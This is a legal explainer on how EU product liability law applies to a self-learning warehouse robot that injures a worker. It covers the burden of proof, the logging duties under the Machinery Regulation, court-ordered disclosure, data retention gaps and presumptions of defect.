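Robots sold up to 8 December 2026 remain under Directive 85/374/EEC. It covers a robot with defective built-in software because the robot is a product, but lawyers disputed whether software alone was one, so a separate model developer may not be liable. The manufacturer can also argue more freely that the defect arose after sale, because the old directive allows this defence even when the manufacturer controls the software. The injured person's best reply is again that the robot's design was defective from the start. Claims under the old rules could continue until late 2036.

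### Does the EU need another liability law?

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for negligence claims under national law. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive could have helped the delivery driver sue the warehouse company for poor oversight of the robot, but it would have done little for the employee, who cannot bring such a claim in Germany.

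Wagner believes the Commission was right to drop it. He accepts that product liability does not cover some harm from AI, but he is thinking of cases such as false statements by chatbots, which he considers better handled by ordinary national law. The German chamber organisation DIHK thinks the new product liability rules already go too far. It fears that easier proof and the end of the €500 deductible will encourage collective actions.

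Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), argued by contrast in 2023 that the Commission's two liability proposals were half-hearted because they relied mainly on disclosure of evidence and narrow presumptions. The Commission has since withdrawn one of them. The 2019 expert group also went further than the final law. It recommended that the development-risk defence should not apply to new digital technologies, and that operators of some especially risky ones should be strictly liable even without a defect.

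Politicians have reopened the debate. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a renewed European approach. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split. One Green MEP remarked that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. That comparison favours the existing Directive, because an exploding charger is a clear example of a defective product.

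Product liability law covers, in most respects, a robot that injures someone because it doesn't stop. It has always covered physical injury, and the rules on control and learning remove the manufacturer's most obvious defence. Narrower gaps remain. A victim receives nothing under the Directive if a court decides that a detector's rare miss was not a defect, or if every liable company is insolvent and the country has no compensation scheme. A person hurt while a company tests a prototype may also have no claim, because the manufacturer can argue that it has not yet placed the robot on the market or put it into service. A law that only made negligence easier to prove would help in some of these cases, and strict liability for operators would help in more.

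### Which countries have adopted the new rules?

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had draft legislation, with Slovakia and the Netherlands among the most advanced. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

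Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports. Austria published a ministry draft in October and closed its consultation on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Austria misses the deadline, its courts must interpret the existing 1988 law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. They could probably interpret it as treating software as a product, but it would be harder to interpret it as removing the manufacturer's defence for defects that its software develops after sale. A person who loses compensation for that reason might be able to claim it from the Austrian state instead.

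## Can an injured person prove what the controller did?

An injured person often can't prove what the controller did, but can win without that proof under the EU's Product Liability Directive. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over its records, and in some situations the court must presume that the machine was defective. The Machinery Regulation requires some of these records, but manufacturers have to keep the most useful ones for only a year, while the injured person normally has three years to sue.

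### What the employee has to prove

Suppose the warehouse robot sold in February 2027 hits an employee in March 2029 and breaks her leg, and she sues the robot maker. Under Article 10 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, she has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. National law determines how certain the court must be.

The injured person's medical records prove the damage. The defect is harder to prove, because she knows that the robot failed to stop in time but not why. The robot has a learned person detector that triggers the stop and keeps learning, and a separate learned controller that sets the speed. The detector may have recognised her too late. Or it may have triggered the stop on time while the controller was driving the robot at 2.0 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, or with too heavy a load.

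If the detector is updated weekly and her expert examines it nine months after the accident, it will have been updated about 39 times. Even with the right version, the expert cannot tell from its parameters why it missed someone. The detector, the controller and the map may also come from three companies, each with an interest in blaming the others. This matters less if she sues the robot maker, because she then does not have to identify the faulty component.

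In its withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission warned that AI's opacity, autonomy and complexity could make proof "excessively difficult, if not impossible". These features also make it hard to prove a defect.

### What the robot has to record

Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation contains several duties to record or display information.

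| Information | Machines covered | How long | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of interventions in the software and changes to it or its configuration | All | Not specified | None |
| Which safety-relevant software is installed now | All | At all times | None |
| Log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale | All | Five years after the upload | "Exclusively" to show conformity to authorities on request |
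| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | Self-evolving machines designed for varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection | "Exclusively" to show conformity to authorities on request |

The five-year log helps the employee only if someone kept a copy of the software. Under CENELEC's December 2025 draft of EN 50742, the log must record the type of each intervention, provide a way to order events, such as a time stamp, and show whether anyone has deleted the log. It can identify software by a version number or a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. An expert can use a checksum to confirm that a saved copy is the right version, but cannot reconstruct the software from it.

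The draft standard also excludes actions that put the machine into a safe state, such as a person interrupting a light curtain. The log may therefore show that the detector changed on 3 March but not whether it triggered a stop on the day of the accident. That information belongs in the decision data kept for one year, which the draft does not cover. The Regulation does not specify what those data must contain.

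### What may go unrecorded

The duty to record decisions covers only systems that ensure a safety function. If the motion controller officially has no safety role, the manufacturer does not have to record the speeds the controller set, even if speed caused the accident.

The duty applies only to machines with self-evolving behaviour, so a frozen detector may also fall outside it. How that disputed term is interpreted could therefore determine whether anyone has a record of what the detector did.

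Even when the duty applies, the records may not show the most important event, which is the detector missing a person. The detector would record either nothing or a decision that the aisle was clear. Only the camera image would show that the decision was wrong, and it is debatable whether "data on the safety related decision-making process" includes images. Keeping every image would be expensive, because a camera that saves ten 100 kB images a second produces 3.6 GB an hour, or about 17 TB in a year of 4,800 working hours. A manufacturer might save only the images around each stop, but missing a person does not trigger a stop.

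### Event recorders and replay

An event recorder avoids most of this cost by continually overwriting its data and saving the last few seconds when it detects a collision. New cars in the EU must have one. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders, to store sensor data and the robot's internal state. The Machinery Regulation does not require such a complete record.

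Two time stamps could reveal a lot about why the robot hit the employee. Suppose the data show that the detector ordered the stop when she was standing still 1.0 m away, and a bumper switch recorded the moment of contact. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, a robot at 2.0 m/s would hit her after 0.57 s. A robot at 1.5 m/s that braked at only 1.5 m/s² because of a heavy load would hit her after 0.94 s. An expert could distinguish the two explanations without understanding either model.

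If the detector is in question, an expert can replay the accident by loading the saved version and giving it the saved images. The expert can then change one thing at a time, such as removing the plastic wrap from the image, and see whether the detector triggers a stop. This shows what the detector responds to, even if nobody can interpret its parameters. If the detector keeps learning, the expert needs a copy of its parameters from the time of the accident, which the Regulation does not clearly require anyone to keep.

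Courts should be careful with software meant to show a model's reasons, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it. Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that some popular methods of this kind produced nearly the same picture after the researchers replaced the model's parameters with random numbers. Such a picture may look convincing in court even if it depends very little on the model.

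### What a court can order

Under Article 9 of the Directive, the employee can ask the court to order disclosure once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A medical report and a colleague who saw the robot drive into her would probably be enough. The robot maker must then disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court would probably refuse a request for every file about the robot, but it should grant one for the detector's data from the ten minutes before the accident.

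The recitals to the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) add that the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A court could therefore order the robot maker to turn raw data into a table of times and distances. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form if the cost is proportionate.

The robot maker may object that the model is a trade secret. This does not automatically defeat the request, but the court must weigh the maker's interest in secrecy against the employee's interest in proving her claim. The court can limit who sees the documents and who attends the hearing, or allow only redacted copies. It might sensibly let an independent expert test the saved model on the maker's premises and give the employee the results but not the parameters.

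The robot maker can request evidence too, if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence. For example, it might ask for a video that the employee took on her phone.

The data may be on the employer's server, since CENELEC's draft allows storage outside the machine. If the robot maker can retrieve them through its data connection, they are arguably still at its disposal. Otherwise the employee depends on national law, because the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. National law also governs disclosure before a lawsuit. German courts, for example, can appoint an expert to examine a robot before anyone sues.

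### Data kept "exclusively" for the authorities

The robot maker's best objection is that the Machinery Regulation requires the five-year log and the decision data "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to an authority. On a strict reading, nobody may use them for any other purpose, including a compensation claim.

The strict reading goes too far, because it would also prevent the robot maker from checking its own robots' data for late stops and from using the data to defend itself in court. It makes more sense to read "exclusively" as limiting why the manufacturer has to record the data, so that an authority cannot demand more recording for some other purpose. A court's order would then be based on the Product Liability Directive, which has no exception for such data.

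The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) faced a similar problem in *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023). A Swedish builder sued a client for payment. The client disputed the hours worked and asked for the electronic staff register, which the builder had to keep for tax inspections and which a third company held. The Court ruled that data protection law did not bar using the register as evidence. The national court had to consider whether disclosure was necessary and proportionate, whether witnesses would be enough, and whether to conceal the workers' identities.

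The analogy supports the employee but does not settle her case. The judgment concerned personal data, and the builder kept the register "principally", not exclusively, for the tax authority. The judgment helps her more directly if the robot maker objects that the camera images show her colleagues, because a court could order the maker to blur their faces. In a later employment dispute, the Court found that data protection law does not automatically exclude evidence, even if it was obtained in breach of that law, according to Digital Watch's *EU court weighs GDPR and digital evidence in employment dispute*.

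The employee can avoid part of the dispute by asking for the evidence of software changes, which Annex III covers in a separate requirement that doesn't use the word "exclusively". That evidence would show that the detector had changed, but not what it decided in March 2029.

### One year of data, three years to sue

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2029 | The robot injures the employee |
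| March 2030 | The duty to keep the decision data from the accident ends |
| March 2032 | The three-year period to sue ends, if she knew of the defect and the liable company from the start |
| February 2037 | Her right to compensation expires if she has not sued |

If she first consults a lawyer in the summer of 2030, the robot maker may already have lawfully deleted the decision data. She could easily wait that long, because accident insurance pays her medical costs first and she may not think of suing. Her lawyer or the insurer should therefore write to the robot maker and the employer as soon as possible, asking them to preserve the data.

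The Directive requires a court to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. This presumption probably does not cover data that the robot maker deleted on schedule, because the maker no longer has that data at its disposal. If the maker deleted the data after receiving the injured person's letter, national rules on destroying evidence may help her.

Under the recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks the legally required means to log information about its operation. A robot maker that never recorded the data therefore faces this presumption, but a company that recorded the decisions and deleted them after 366 days avoids it. The employee lacks the evidence in either case.

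The five-year log has a smaller gap. If the robot maker uploads a faulty version in 2027 and the robot injures someone in 2033, the required five years will already have passed. CENELEC's draft partly closes this gap by requiring the log to keep at least the most recent intervention of each type.

### When the court must presume a defect

The employee can obtain a presumption in other ways, such as by showing that the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. If the robot was driving at 2.0 m/s with only 1.0 m in which to stop, it breached Annex III. But she may be unable to prove this without a record of its speed.

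An "obvious malfunction" during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use also leads to a presumption. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that drives into someone standing still in a well-lit aisle would probably qualify, and a witness or security footage could prove it without data from the controller. If that person had stepped out from behind a shelf half a second before the collision, the malfunction would be much less obvious.

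The presumption in Article 10(4), designed for complex technology, applies if, despite disclosure, the employee faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, and shows that whatever she cannot fully prove is at least likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty. She has to argue that the difficulty exists, but she does not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works. The Directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so courts in different countries may at first apply different thresholds.

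The injured person might show that the robot had stopped late three times that month and that its detector had changed twice. This would not establish why the robot hit her, but it could well show that a defect was likely. Without such evidence, the accident alone might not be enough, since she could have walked into the robot's path.

Once the injured person has proved a defect, causation should rarely be hard to establish. The court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect, such as a broken leg from a robot that stops too late.

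The robot maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It might replay the accident to show that the detector ordered the stop in time, and prove that the brakes failed because the employer had fitted the wrong pads. It can also argue that the case was not excessively difficult to prove. But it needs records for most of this, so a company that deletes its data after a year may be unable to rebut a presumption in 2031. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep accident data longer than the Regulation requires.

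### Has the burden of proof shifted?

According to the law firm CMS, many respondents to the public consultation before the Directive considered the burden of proof an obstacle. Chambers' *Defective by design* explains that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them, which has long hindered claims. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had called for a full reversal of the burden, so that manufacturers would have to prove their products were not defective.

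Companies fear that the new rules come close to reversing the burden of proof. Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted*, a legal commentary, stresses that claimants may obtain disclosure if their claim is merely "plausible" and a presumption of defect if the defect is merely "likely". It refers readers to a companion article whose title includes "Reversal of Burden of Proof". DIHK has similar concerns about easier proof.

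The recitals expressly reject reversing the burden of proof, and the employee would still lose if she proved only that a robot hit her and that robots are complicated. But in practice, evidence of a few late stops and a credible witness may be enough to leave the robot maker with the harder case to prove.

The presumptions help less when both sides agree on the facts. If the records show that the detector missed the injured person, the court still has to decide whether a rare miss is a defect, and more evidence about the controller won't settle that.
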